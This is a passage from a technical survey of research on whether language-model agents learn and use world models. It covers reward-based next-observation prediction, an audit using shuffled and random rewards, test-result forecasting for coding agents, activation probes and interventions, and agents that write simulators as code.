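In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) turned prediction into a task with verifiable rewards. Their model predicts the next state of a text game or a web page, and a rule scores the prediction, for example by counting the properties it got right. They reported better predictions, but their world models are separate from the agents that might use them.

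In SPA (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a single model first learns to describe a game's current state and predict the next one, through supervised fine-tuning on its own play, and then trains to win. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised the success rate from 25.6% to 59.8% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 22.1% to 70.9% on FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. Both games have a few fixed rules, so a model can learn most of the dynamics from a modest amount of play.

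*From Word to World* (2025) tested trained world models in five text environments and found that they could check an action before the agent committed to it, generate practice sessions, or give a model a head start before reinforcement learning. How much they helped depended on how complex the environment was and whether the training data covered the situations the agent encountered.

### Reinforcement World Model Learning, step by step

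*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Yu, Peng et al., 2026) describes a method (RWML) that needs no expert demonstrations and no reward for finishing tasks. Its main test was ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin.

1. The model attempts 2,048 training tasks three times each. Every step yields a training example, made up of the history so far, the action and the observation that came back.
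2. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on a tenth of the data, tries to predict the rest. The researchers discard 90% of the examples it finds too easy, which leaves 15,813.
3. Given a history and an action, the model reasons in writing and then predicts the next observation.
4. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, processes the prediction and the real observation. The reward is 1 if the cosine similarity of the two lists is above 0.8, and 0 otherwise.
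5. GRPO compares eight predictions for the same example and makes the rewarded ones likelier.

In one example, the task was to put a knife on a side table and the action was to go to a countertop. The trained model reasoned that countertops usually hold kitchen items and predicted a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The countertop actually held two butter knives, two forks, a spoon, a spatula, a mug, two sponges and some bottles. The prediction was reasonable, but it was wrong about the one item the agent needed, because ALFWorld treats a knife and a butter knife as different objects. Walking to a countertop only reveals what was already there, so the model was mostly guessing a hidden part of the current state from general knowledge of kitchens rather than predicting the effect of an action.

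Training made the predictions much better. On new examples from ALFWorld, the share of predictions that earned the reward rose from 16.8% to 76.2%. Human annotators accepted 11% of predictions before training and 67% after. They did not know which model had made each prediction, and they accepted only those with all the information critical to the task.

Yu, Peng and colleagues also tested the method on τ²-Bench, where an agent uses tools to handle customer-service requests. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B for τ²-Bench.

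| Training | ALFWorld tasks solved | τ²-Bench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Same data, rewarded only for a well-formed answer | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| SFT on the next observation | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RWML | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| RWML, then task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

RWML more than doubled the success rate on ALFWorld without rewarding the model for success, and it gave later ordinary reinforcement learning a better starting point. SFT on the same observations made the agent worse. Yu, Peng and colleagues argue that SFT rewards exact wording, while RWML's embedding-based reward also gives credit for paraphrases. They also had to do SFT without reasoning, because their data contained none.

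Training with a format-only reward tested whether the improvement came from more exposure to the environment or neater output. It barely helped, so the paper attributes the improvement to learning to predict.

The method's results depend heavily on how predictions are scored and which training examples are kept. When a large language model, instead of the embedding, scored the predictions from 0 to 1, success on ALFWorld fell to 3.6%, because the model sometimes gave high scores to predictions that showed no understanding of the environment. Keeping all the easy examples was just as bad, because on average 43% of the untrained model's actions were invalid, and these dominated the training data. In a small trial on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, RWML raised the success rate only from 3.1% to 5.6%. The share of tool calls that produced errors fell from 41.8% to 31.6%.

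### Predicting and acting in the same update

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PaW, a method that trains on the observations plain GRPO leaves out of the update. PaW trains the model on the reward and on predicting the next observation at the same time, using the attempts the model already makes for reward training. The finished agent runs exactly like an ordinary one and makes no explicit predictions.

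Many observations contain text that nobody could predict, such as product names and random identifiers. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, the gradient on that token's logit has size 1 − p, so the least predictable tokens have the largest gradients. Lu and colleagues use 1 − p as the loss instead, which changes the size to p(1 − p). For a token with a probability of 0.01, this reduces the gradient from 0.99 to 0.0099. They also ignore tokens that the model already predicts confidently, and train only on the observations that followed its least certain actions. They give the prediction loss more weight on tasks that the agent usually fails. The weight is 1 minus the average return across a group of attempts at the same task, measured as a share of the maximum return. If six of eight attempts succeed and the rest earn nothing, the weight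 is 0.25.

With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, PaW raised GRPO's success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With 7 billion parameters, the gains were 3 points on ALFWorld and 4 on WebShop. When PaW was added to GiGPO, a stronger method related to GRPO, the larger model gained only 1 point on ALFWorld. Prediction may help less when an agent is already good, or there may be less room for improvement at a 91% success rate.

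*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), from Alibaba, is the largest project of this kind. It trained two models, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, to predict what an environment will return in seven domains, including terminals, software engineering, web browsing and Android phones. The training used more than 10 million recorded interactions and included mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

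They report two benefits. Agents that practised inside the simulator improved more than agents that trained only in real environments, partly because the developers could tell the simulator to create specific problems. For example, they could ask for a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space, so that installing a large package would fail partway through. This result shows only that good practice helps, just as a flight simulator improves pilots without teaching them to simulate aircraft. The second benefit bears more directly on whether learning to predict helps an agent act. A model trained first as a world model did better on seven agent benchmarks after it became an agent.

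The Qwen Team cite Richens and colleagues' theorem in support of training agents this way. The theorem implies that a competent agent has a world model, but not that improving an agent's world model will make it more competent.

### An audit with wrong targets and coin flips

All of these methods compare an agent that trained on predictions with one that did not. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, compared agents that had the same training but different rewards. They repeated RWML's training on ALFWorld with the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, using 20,000 recorded steps and three versions of the reward:

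- With true targets, a prediction earned 1 if it was close enough to what really happened, as in RWML.
- With mismatched targets, the researchers shuffled the real observations among the training examples, so they scored each prediction against what had followed some other action.
- With coin flips, each prediction earned 0 or 1 at random, whatever it contained.

Training on true targets teaches a model the transition probabilities, at least as far as they show up in observations. Mismatched targets can teach it only how common each kind of observation is overall, so it learns how ALFWorld's messages read but not which action leads to which message. Training on the coin flips doesn't teach it how the messages read or how common they are.

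The trained agents then attempted every test task 64 times. The prompt listed the actions available at each step, as in the original RWML tests. Another language model judged whether each agent correctly predicted the effect of an action, over 1,200 steps that were not in the training data.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 | Correct predictions | Steps with no action carried out | Steps spent repeating a cycle |
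|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% | 63.3% | 24.7% |
| True targets | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Mismatched targets | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 14.3% | 2.1% |
| Coin flips | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% | 19.5% | 1.9% |

Training with true targets reproduced RWML's success, but mismatched targets produced 89% of the same gain in pass@1, and coin flips produced 73%. By the eighth attempt, the agent trained with true targets no longer led the one trained with mismatched targets, and with 64 attempts the coin-flip agent solved the most tasks.

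The coin-flip agent's predictions also improved somewhat, so the agent with mismatched targets is a better test of whether an agent can succeed more often without predicting better. Its success rate tripled even though its training cannot have taught it anything new about which actions have which effects. Its score of 27.3% doesn't prove that it knew less than before, because the training had taught it to answer exactly this question wrongly, and it may have kept its old knowledge for use when acting.

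In one attempt, this agent was holding an apple in front of an open microwave. It predicted that heating the apple there would not work because the apple was not inside, considered using the stove, and then tried the microwave just in case. That worked, and the agent went on to complete the task. Its wrong prediction did no harm because it tried the action anyway.

### When the agent has to write its own actions

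A list of possible actions makes the task easier, since the agent only has to pick one. Che and colleagues expected correct knowledge of the environment to matter more without the list. They ran the same agents on ALFWorld without it, and trained new ones for ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments that never provides a list.

| Training | ALFWorld without list, pass@1 | ALFWorld without list, pass@64 | ScienceWorld, pass@1 | ScienceWorld, pass@64 | ScienceWorld, correct predictions |
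|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% | 36.7% |
| True targets | 9.0% | 52.9% | 1.7% | 11.5% | 71.7% |
| Mismatched targets | 14.5% | 70.8% | 1.1% | 14.5% | 10.1% |
| Coin flips | 14.3% | 74.1% | 1.3% | 16.0% | 33.9% |

On ALFWorld, the agent with true targets now did worst of the three. Its predictions were the most accurate, but 65% of its steps failed to produce an action the game could carry out, compared with 50% for the agent with mismatched targets. Knowing what an action would do evidently did not help it phrase the action correctly or notice that it was impossible.

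On ScienceWorld, training with true targets nearly doubled prediction accuracy and gave the best pass@1, but all the agents performed so poorly that the differences mean little. The coin-flip agent's predictions became slightly less accurate, yet it solved 32 of 200 tasks at least once, compared with 19 for the untrained model.

Che and colleagues found a similar pattern with a training method other than GRPO, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the next observation. Showing the copy the wrong observation lowered prediction accuracy from 59.1% to 43.8%, but pass@1 on ALFWorld, with actions listed, fell only from 29.3% to 26.7%.

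They also trained a vision model of similar size with coin-flip rewards for VisualWebArena, where agents browse websites from screenshots. Its pass@64 rose from 34.8% to 39.8%, a gain of 10 tasks out of 201 (95% interval 1 to 19). There was no version with true targets for comparison. RLVR on mathematics often narrows the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts, so it is striking that random rewards may have widened it here. A rise in pass@64 is therefore not enough to show that an agent has learned about its environment.

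### How a random reward could help

Before training, almost two thirds of the agent's steps on ALFWorld achieved nothing, and a quarter were spent in loops. Training with any of the three rewards largely eliminated both problems. The trained agents also more often mentioned objects they had seen and compared possible actions in their reasoning. An agent can improve a lot in these ways without knowing any more about what its actions will do.

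Che and colleagues compared the agents at 710 fixed points in the game to see whether knowledge affected their choice of actions. On average, the agent with true targets favoured the real next observation over a wrong one about 10,000 times more strongly than the agent with mismatched targets. But after reasoning, the two agents chose similar actions, which differed more from the untrained model's than from each other.

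It is less clear how rewards assigned by coin flip could cause such changes. Each prediction is as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one, so on average the reward favours no prediction over another. GRPO limits the size of each change, which affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, but this limit should hardly ever have applied because the experiment made only one update per batch. The training also included a small bonus for varied output. With no informative reward to oppose it, that bonus might have encouraged the agent to consider more options, which would fit its high pass@64. The changes could also be luck, since the audit reports one trained model for each condition and random updates could happen to help, but this would have to have happened in all three environments.

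The result also seems to conflict with RWML's own control, in which a reward for well-formed answers barely helped. The likely reason is that GRPO updates the model based on differences in reward within a group of attempts. Once the model almost always writes well-formed answers, all eight attempts in a group earn the same reward and training stops. Rewards assigned by coin flip would all match less than 1% of the time, so they keep changing the model until the end of training. The format-only control therefore ruled out exposure to the data as the cause of the improvement, but probably didn't rule out prolonged updating.

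Another of the audit's experiments supports this explanation. Che and colleagues scored each group of predictions against the true observations, then shuffled the scores within the group, so that a prediction could receive another one's reward. The shuffled rewards were as uninformative as coin flips about which predictions were accurate, but groups in which every prediction had the same score still produced no update. With actions listed, the agent trained on shuffled rewards had a pass@64 of 71.5%, compared with 56.2% for the untrained model and 87.2% for the coin-flip agent.

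### What correct predictions still contributed

The audit shows that when an agent trains on predictions, predicts better and then succeeds more often, the better predictions may not be the reason. The same doubt applies to PaW and to the warm-up stage of Qwen-AgentWorld until someone repeats those experiments with mismatched observations.

Correct predictions may still be useful. In the listed setting, true targets beat mismatched ones by 2.8 points and coin flips by 6.9 points at pass@1. Shuffling the scores lowered the performance of the agent with true targets by 8.9 points, but that of the agent with mismatched targets by only 2.8, so some of the loss probably reflects the value of correct content. Each condition had only one training run, so it is unknown how much of any of these differences would survive a second. Even a small benefit at pass@1 would matter in practice, since a deployed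 agent usually gets one attempt.

Correct content also had little chance to make a difference in this experiment, because the model began with so many basic faults that almost any training might have fixed some of them. Yu, Peng and colleagues found that stronger models gained more from RWML on τ²-Bench than Qwen2.5-7B did, which suggests that a model needs some skill before it can use what it knows about consequences. The audit also did not test training on prediction followed by training on task success, the combination that gave RWML's best result. Learning to predict might help more there, because the later stage could teach the agent to use its predictions.

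An agent in a text game also loses little by trying things. Opening the wrong cupboard uses one of its 30 steps. The prompts also did not ask the agent to predict anything before it acted. Correct predictions should matter more to a coding agent that cannot run the tests that decide its reward.

### Forecasting test results instead of messages

For a coding agent, the next observation is often the wrong thing to predict. When the agent in the page-count example edits the division, its editing tool returns the same message confirming that the file has changed, whether the agent adds 1 or rounds up correctly. A model could therefore predict the message perfectly without knowing which edit works.

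Yong Yu (2026), in *Predict the Product, Not the Observation*, makes this argument and proposes that coding agents forecast the state of the software they are building, meaning whether the code will pass the official tests and how the program will behave when someone runs it. The training method, PreVision, inserts verified forecasts into the reasoning in an agent's attempts at important decision points. The agent learns to make such forecasts itself and to act on them.

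On real repository tasks, PreVision raised the success rate by 10.4 percentage points on the SWE-MM collection and by 7.7 points on a collection combining SWE-rebench V2 and ScaleSWE, compared with training the same agent without forecasts. The agent's forecasts also became more accurate.

*ANTE* (2026) trains coding agents in a similar way and gives an example of how a forecast might help. One of a repository's 242 tests fails because of a function that reads dates. Changing what the function returns would fix that test but break three other parts of the program that call it. Adding a default value would fix the test without breaking those parts. An agent that only reacts to results might make the first change, see the target test pass and submit. An agent that forecasts the results of the full test suite for both changes would choose the second, and can then run the tests to check.

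PreVision outperformed ordinary training, but correct forecasts may not be the reason. An agent trained on reasoning that contains forecasts also learns to pause before important decisions and consider more than one outcome. Those habits could help even if the forecasts were wrong, as apparently happened in ALFWorld. To meet the audit's standard, PreVision would have to beat a version trained on forecasts of the same length and form, in the same places, but taken from other attempts.

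That control would be harsher in PreVision than in ALFWorld, where the wrong observations appeared only in the prediction exercises. In PreVision, a wrong forecast would appear in the agent's reasoning just before an action that contradicted it, such as "all tests will pass" before yet another edit. The agent might learn to ignore its own reasoning and then do badly for reasons unrelated to prediction. A fairer comparison might add a version in which the agent stops at the same points and asks what the edit will do to the tests, but doesn't answer. If that version gained 9 of the 10.4 points, most of the benefit would come from stopping to think rather than from predicting the result.

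Verified forecasts also provide feedback on individual steps, which plain GRPO lacks. For example, a verified forecast that the tests will still fail after the fourth edit marks that edit as inadequate. The agent could learn from this which edits tend to be good and choose them by habit. It would then forecast accurately and succeed more often, but without using its forecasts to choose edits. An evaluator could test whether a trained agent uses its forecasts by changing one in its reasoning from "pass" to "fail" and seeing whether it still submits the patch.

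There are two reasons to expect PreVision to do better on such tests than RWML did. What the agent should do next depends directly on whether the official tests will pass, but usually not on what is on a countertop. The agent also can't look up the answer, because the tests it can run may give different results from the official ones.

*Software World Models* (2026) trained a coding agent on the recorded effects of changes to one part of a larger system. The agent became better at identifying which other services a change would affect, and it left fewer of them broken. But a forecast's overall accuracy did not determine how much it helped, because the location and type of its errors also mattered. For example, an agent can safely be wrong about services it was never going to break.

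Conversely, a mediocre predictor can be valuable when testing the options is slow. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), a language model had to predict which of two machine-learning programs would score better without running either. It was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Running one of these programs can take up to nine hours, while a prediction takes about a second. An agent that used the predictions to decide which programs to run converged six times faster than agents that relied on execution, and its results were 6% better.

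## Searching for an environment model inside the network

A coding agent may choose an edit because of a forecast it never writes down, and tests of its written answers would miss that forecast. The theorem that a broadly competent policy determines a model does not help, because it concerns the agent's choices and not the computation behind them. Researchers therefore examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token.

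### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that reads a given fact from the activations. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, fitted probes to the residual stream, a running list of numbers to which each layer of the network adds its result. In their models the list h has 2,048 entries. They recorded h at many points in an agent's work and labelled each point with a fact, such as whether the code passed its tests at that moment. They then fitted weights w and a constant b so that

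p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

came out near 1 where the fact held and near 0 where it did not. If the probe also works on tasks left out of the fitting, the activations carry information about the fact. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier might work out the answer for itself. They also fit probes to shuffled labels, which should score no better than chance.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a minimal example. Let Z be 0 or 1, and suppose a network gives its first answer a score of 0 and its second a score of Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the network picks the first answer whatever Z is, but a probe can still decode Z from the second score.

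Something similar happens in real models. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, lists of six names with a task for each, followed by distracting text, and then asked for one name's task. The model answered wrong in 272 of 400 trials, but in 225 of those 272, a probe picked the right task from the model's activations.

An intervention tests whether a network uses information by changing the activations and observing what the network does. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, which corrected 174 of 271 wrong answers. A random push of the same size corrected 21. The later layers could therefore use the information, although the model had not used it well without the intervention. To show that a network normally relies on a fact, a researcher has to overwrite the fact with a false one while the network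 is working well and check that its behaviour changes to match.

*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) uses a test that falls between a probe and an intervention. The test moves an activation into a prompt that lacks the original program and checks whether the model's remaining layers can still produce the answer.

### Boards, robots and repositories

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on transcripts of Othello games. It learned to predict legal next moves without being given the board or the rules. Probes could recover the contents of each square from its activations. When the researchers edited those activations to change a piece's colour, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if it classified pieces as belonging to the current player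 or the opponent instead of as black or white.

To represent the board after thirty moves, the network has to compute how each move changed the board, so it must have learned something about transitions as well as positions. But those moves had already been made, and the experiment did not test whether the network computes the result of a move before choosing it.

Jin and Rinard (2024) found a similar encoding in a model trained on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Linear probes recovered the robot's current state partway through a program and states it would reach later. To test whether the probes had simply learned to work out these states from the commands, Jin and Rinard redefined the commands, for example by swapping left and right, and trained new probes to predict the states that the redefined programs would produce. The new probes were less accurate, which suggests that the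 original probes relied on the model's own representation of what the commands do.

Silva and colleagues extended this work to real repositories. They recorded 22,714 attempts by two open models at 1,231 software tasks and fitted probes for four properties of the code. They measured each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random case where the property holds above a random case where it does not. Guessing gets 0.5. The best probes for whether the code passed all its tests reached 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2. The best probes for whether the agent had broken a test that used to pass, as adding 1 does in the page-count example, reached 0.75 for Laguna-XS.2 and slightly more for the Qwen model.

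Probes for the state of the code up to about 25 steps later also beat chance, which Silva and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents anticipate programs they haven't written yet. But the probes could beat chance without any such anticipation. The agents typically made two edits in about 52 steps, so the code was often unchanged 25 steps later. A probe that detected which tasks were easy would also beat chance at any distance, which may be why scores on one benchmark levelled off at about 0.60 even 50 steps ahead.

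Whether the code passes its tests now is also a fact about the current state, and the agent may have just read it in the terminal. A transition model would have to distinguish the results of different edits to the same code, and these probes did not test for that. Silva and colleagues did not intervene on the activations either, and they acknowledge that their results do not show that the agents use this information.

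### Good directions from a bad map

A network can encode its position well and still have an incoherent model of its surroundings. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on New York taxi routes written as sequences of turns. The models almost always proposed legal turns, and probes could usually read the current intersection from the models' activations.

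The researchers then checked whether the models' answers were consistent with one another. Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations, but the models often treated them differently. A map reconstructed from their answers contained streets that do not exist, some of which would need flyovers to cross others. When the researchers forced occasional detours, models trained on efficient routes often failed to find a valid way to the destination.

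Models trained on random walks through the city performed much better and implied a far more accurate map. Efficient drivers seldom take a wrong turn, so a model can imitate them without learning how to recover from one. RLVR may therefore have an advantage over imitating expert demonstrations, because the agent makes mistakes during training and observes what follows. This advantage may fade as the agent improves and makes fewer mistakes.

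In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested what models carry over to new tasks. They trained a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets well, then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on them. The predicted forces followed no sensible law, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another, although a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed little new data for this task. Models trained on Othello tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. That is enough to predict the next move, but it would cause errors on a task that depended on the whole board.

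A coding agent that had only learned to match fixes to error messages might work well on ordinary bugs but fail after an unusual edit, much as the taxi models failed after a detour.

### A Rubik's Cube before and after GRPO

If a clearer internal state helps a model learn from rewards, then improving the state first should increase the gains from reinforcement learning. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, tested this on the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. It has about 3.67 million possible states, and none is more than 11 moves from the solution. They trained small eight-layer transformers in three ways:

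- Standard training taught the model to predict the moves of an optimal solution from a scrambled cube.
- State pretraining first taught it to predict the colours of all 24 squares after each of a series of random moves, and then the optimal moves.
- Joint training taught it the optimal moves and the resulting colours together.

The second and third explicitly train the network in a transition model, since it has to work out what each move does. Linear probes read the cube's state more accurately from both models than from the standard one.

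The intervention replaced the cube in the network's activations with another. Let v_i be the direction that the probe associates with the present colour of square i, and u_i the direction for its colour on the new cube. The new activation is

h_new = h − Σ (v_i·h / ‖v_i‖²) v_i + Σ α_i u_i,

which removes the old colours and adds the new ones. Gupta and colleagues raised each α_i until the probe clearly read the new colour, and then rescaled the result to its original length. The new cube was always as far from solved as the old one and shared no good next move with it, so a good move for the new cube could not be a good move for the old one. Over 36,440 trials, the intervention worked more often on the two models with explicit state training, which suggests that they relied more on the encoded state.

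The researchers then trained copies of each model on half the data and applied GRPO using the other half, giving a reward of 1 for a solved cube and 0 otherwise. GRPO improved the models more than continuing their original training did, especially on cubes far from solved. The models with explicit state training gained more from GRPO than the standard model did, and state pretraining did better than joint training.

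State pretraining used additional sequences of random moves, so some of its advantage may come from extra training. Joint training also helped, even though it used the same cubes and solutions as standard training, so extra training is a less likely explanation for its advantage. However, Che and colleagues' audit showed that a version trained on the wrong colours would be a better control. The researchers probed the models only before GRPO, so the experiment shows that a better world model can make reward training more effective, but not whether reward training improves the world model.

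### Rewards that fail to teach the state

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) addressed that second question with small recurrent networks trained from scratch. In the simplest task, a string of 0s and 1s appears one symbol at a time. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. It earns a reward only if the number of 1s is even at the end, so it has to keep track of a hidden state, the running parity. Networks of the same kind learned the state perfectly when trained on it directly, so a failure to learn it from rewards could not be due to a lack of capacity.

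In 106 of 153 randomly generated tasks of this type, networks trained on reward encoded the state poorly. This happened in 86 of the 103 tasks in which, as in parity, no symbol ever erases the effect of earlier ones, compared with 20 of the other 50. This may be because a later random symbol can reverse the effect of an early choice, so the final reward carries almost no information about whether that choice was good.

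Only 2 of the 106 agents that encoded the state poorly reached 85% of the best possible reward. A high reward in these tasks was decent evidence that the agent had learned the state, presumably because there were few shortcuts, whereas a coding agent that can rerun its tests has many more.

Prediction helped on one difficult counting task. When an extra symbol revealed the state 10% of the time, agents that also learned to predict this symbol earned 0.93 of the best possible reward, against 0.90 without the prediction task. On episodes longer than any in training, they scored 0.80 with the prediction task and 0.61 without it. Learning to predict pure noise brought no benefit, whereas random targets did help in Che and colleagues' audit. Uninformative training had less to fix here because these agents had no malformed commands to unlearn.

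### New features, unchanged errors

Reward training might change a large model in ways that nobody thought to probe for. Researchers can look for such changes without labels by using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics or phrases. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* applied a dictionary of 24,576 features to a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters at 29 checkpoints during RLVR. The paper scored each feature by how much more active that feature was on words typical of reasoning than on other words. The scores of thirteen features began near zero and rose steadily, and the paper concludes that RLVR built reasoning behaviours that the base model lacked.

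The four features it describes make this conclusion doubtful. One responds to "The final answer is", another to openings such as "Identify the condition", a third to "we can write" before an equation, and the last to words such as "test" and "using". They track how solutions are phrased, and a base model can surely write such phrases. The researchers had fitted the dictionary to the final checkpoint, so it was bound to describe that model better than earlier ones, and they selected the thirteen features from thousands because their scores had risen.

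*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) avoids the dictionary problem by fitting a single dictionary to activations from the base model and all the checkpoints. When the features that changed during training were added to the base model's activations, they recovered around 80% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The paper presents this as evidence that the training mainly draws out abilities the base model already has, which the pass@k results also suggest.

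Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found no change in how a model represents mistakes. They planted an error early in a correct solution to a school word problem, for instance by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect it at a later step that depended on that number. The probes' AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 over 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. Another probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones at the final answer, with an AUC of 0.93, but hardly at all during the reasoning. They conclude that RLVR changed the model's output but not how it represents errors internally.

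However, accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The first checkpoint also came after 200 steps of RLVR, so the probes would have missed any earlier change. In a follow-up with more data, the best layer already had an AUC of 0.98, which left almost no room to improve.

Both studies concern mathematics problems, where nothing responds to the model's actions. Even if their conclusions are right, they provide little evidence about whether agentic training improves a language model's internal model of its environment.

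### Agents probed before and after reward training

The most direct test would be to probe the same coding agent before and after agentic reward training, but no published study appears to have done this. The closest studies use games, simple text environments and programs that a model writes in one go.

In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images as well as text, to play four games. The model's success rate rose from 16% to 78% on FrozenLake and from 13% to 80% on Sokoban. They fitted probes to read simple facts about a picture of the game, such as the number of holes or boxes, from the base model and ten later checkpoints. Probe accuracy in a middle layer of the language model rose from 81% to 92% on FrozenLake and from 48% to 64% on Sokoban, but it barely changed in the part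 that first processes the image. Most of the gain in accuracy came within the first three checkpoints, an early change of the kind Bangera and Gupta could have missed.

The model trained with rewards also answered questions about the pictures more accurately, while the model fine-tuned on expert play did not. Increasing the base model's attention to images, without any training, reproduced part of the improvement. So reward training can improve a model's representation of the state, apparently by helping it make better use of information it already receives. But a model can represent how many boxes there are without representing where a box will go when pushed, and the probes did not test the latter.

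Allchin also gave language models a text version of the hidden-state tasks, without letting them reason in writing. In one task, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B before training identified the state with 87% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. Five of six training runs then reached roughly the best possible reward, but none stayed there. The agent's performance had little to do with how clearly it encoded the state. At two checkpoints from one run's peak, 15 updates apart, the probe's accuracy was 100% and 46%. In another run, the reward fell below that of random play while the probe was still 78% accurate.

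For code, *CodeRL+* (2025) compared a base model, a version trained with GRPO to write programs, and a version also trained to work out the values of variables in its own failed programs. At every layer, linear probes predicted the run-time values of variables most accurately in the third version. The paper draws no conclusion about whether GRPO alone improved the encoding. In a written test of predicting what programs return, GRPO alone raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 60.8% to 66.0%, but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B from 40.7% to 26.9%. With the added training on variable values, the models reached 85.0% and 40.9%, respectively. Rewards for working code do not reliably teach a model what code will do, at least when it writes each program in a single turn.

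A similar study of coding agents would have to probe for the results of actions. In the page-count example, a researcher could show the agent each of the two candidate edits just before its first edit, and train a probe to predict from its activations whether the nine-item test will pass once the candidate edit is made. Higher probe accuracy after the agent's training would suggest a better transition model. To test whether the agent uses that model, the researcher could change "will pass" to "will fail" in the activations and check whether the agent drops the edit.

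The comparison would need a separate probe for each checkpoint, because training can change how a network encodes a fact without removing it. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probes fitted once and probes refitted at each checkpoint showed different trends during later training. Both versions of the agent should also be tested on the same repository states, because a trained agent usually visits a narrower range of states, which can make the states easier to tell apart. When Allchin probed networks on random play instead of their own play, ten networks that had seemed to encode the state no longer appeared to.

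## World models that agents write as programs

Researchers need probes to find what a network's activations encode about its environment, but a coding agent can also write that knowledge down as code. In an unfamiliar environment, it can write a simulator (a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state), check it against what has happened so far, and use it to try out plans. Li and colleagues describe this as moving the world model out of the network's computation and into a file that anyone can inspect, replay and test. The file is a transition model in the strict sense, but it is debatable whether the agent that wrote it has acquired one.

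### The loop on a small grid game

A hypothetical game has a five-by-five grid, with columns and rows numbered from 0 starting at the top left. Positions are written as (column, row). A red piece is at (0, 0), and there are black squares at (2, 0) and (1, 4), a blue square at (4, 1) and a green square at (4, 0). The agent has four numbered buttons and no instructions.

1. Observe. The agent presses button 1, and the piece moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0).
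2. Write the rule. The agent guesses that button 1 moves the piece one square to the right and that the other buttons move it one square down, left and up. It writes this as a function.
3. Replay past moves. The agent presses button 2, and the piece moves to (1, 3). It then runs both recorded moves through the function.
4. Find the mismatch. The function gets the first move right but puts the piece at (1, 1) after the second.
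5. Revise. The agent now guesses that the piece slides until a black square or the edge stops it. This also explains the first move, because the black square at (2, 0) stopped the piece after one step.
6. Plan. The agent guesses that the green square is the goal and searches for a sequence of buttons that reaches it in the simulator. Button 1 should take the piece to (4, 3), and button 4 should then take it to (4, 0).

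The revised function is short:

```
def predict(x, y, button):
    dx, dy = DIRECTION[button]
    while is_free(x + dx, y + dy):
        x, y = x + dx, y + dy
    return x, y
```

When the agent carries out the plan, the second button press goes wrong.

| Move | Button | Where the piece went | First rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
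| 3 | 1 | (4, 3) | (2, 3) | (4, 3) |
| 4 | 4 | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 0) |

The revised rule had passed every replay, but no earlier move had crossed a blue square. The agent might now conclude that blue squares stop the piece, or that button 4 never moves the piece more than two squares. Both rules fit all four moves. Under either rule, pressing button 4 again reaches the green square, so the agent could finish the level with a false rule and carry it into the next one.

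### WorldCoder and tree search

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent built around this loop. After at least ten actions, GPT-4 writes one Python function for the transitions and another for the rewards. If the program contradicts a recorded move, GPT-4 gets the contradiction as input and tries again. The agent plans its actions with the program, but takes a random action 5% of the time.

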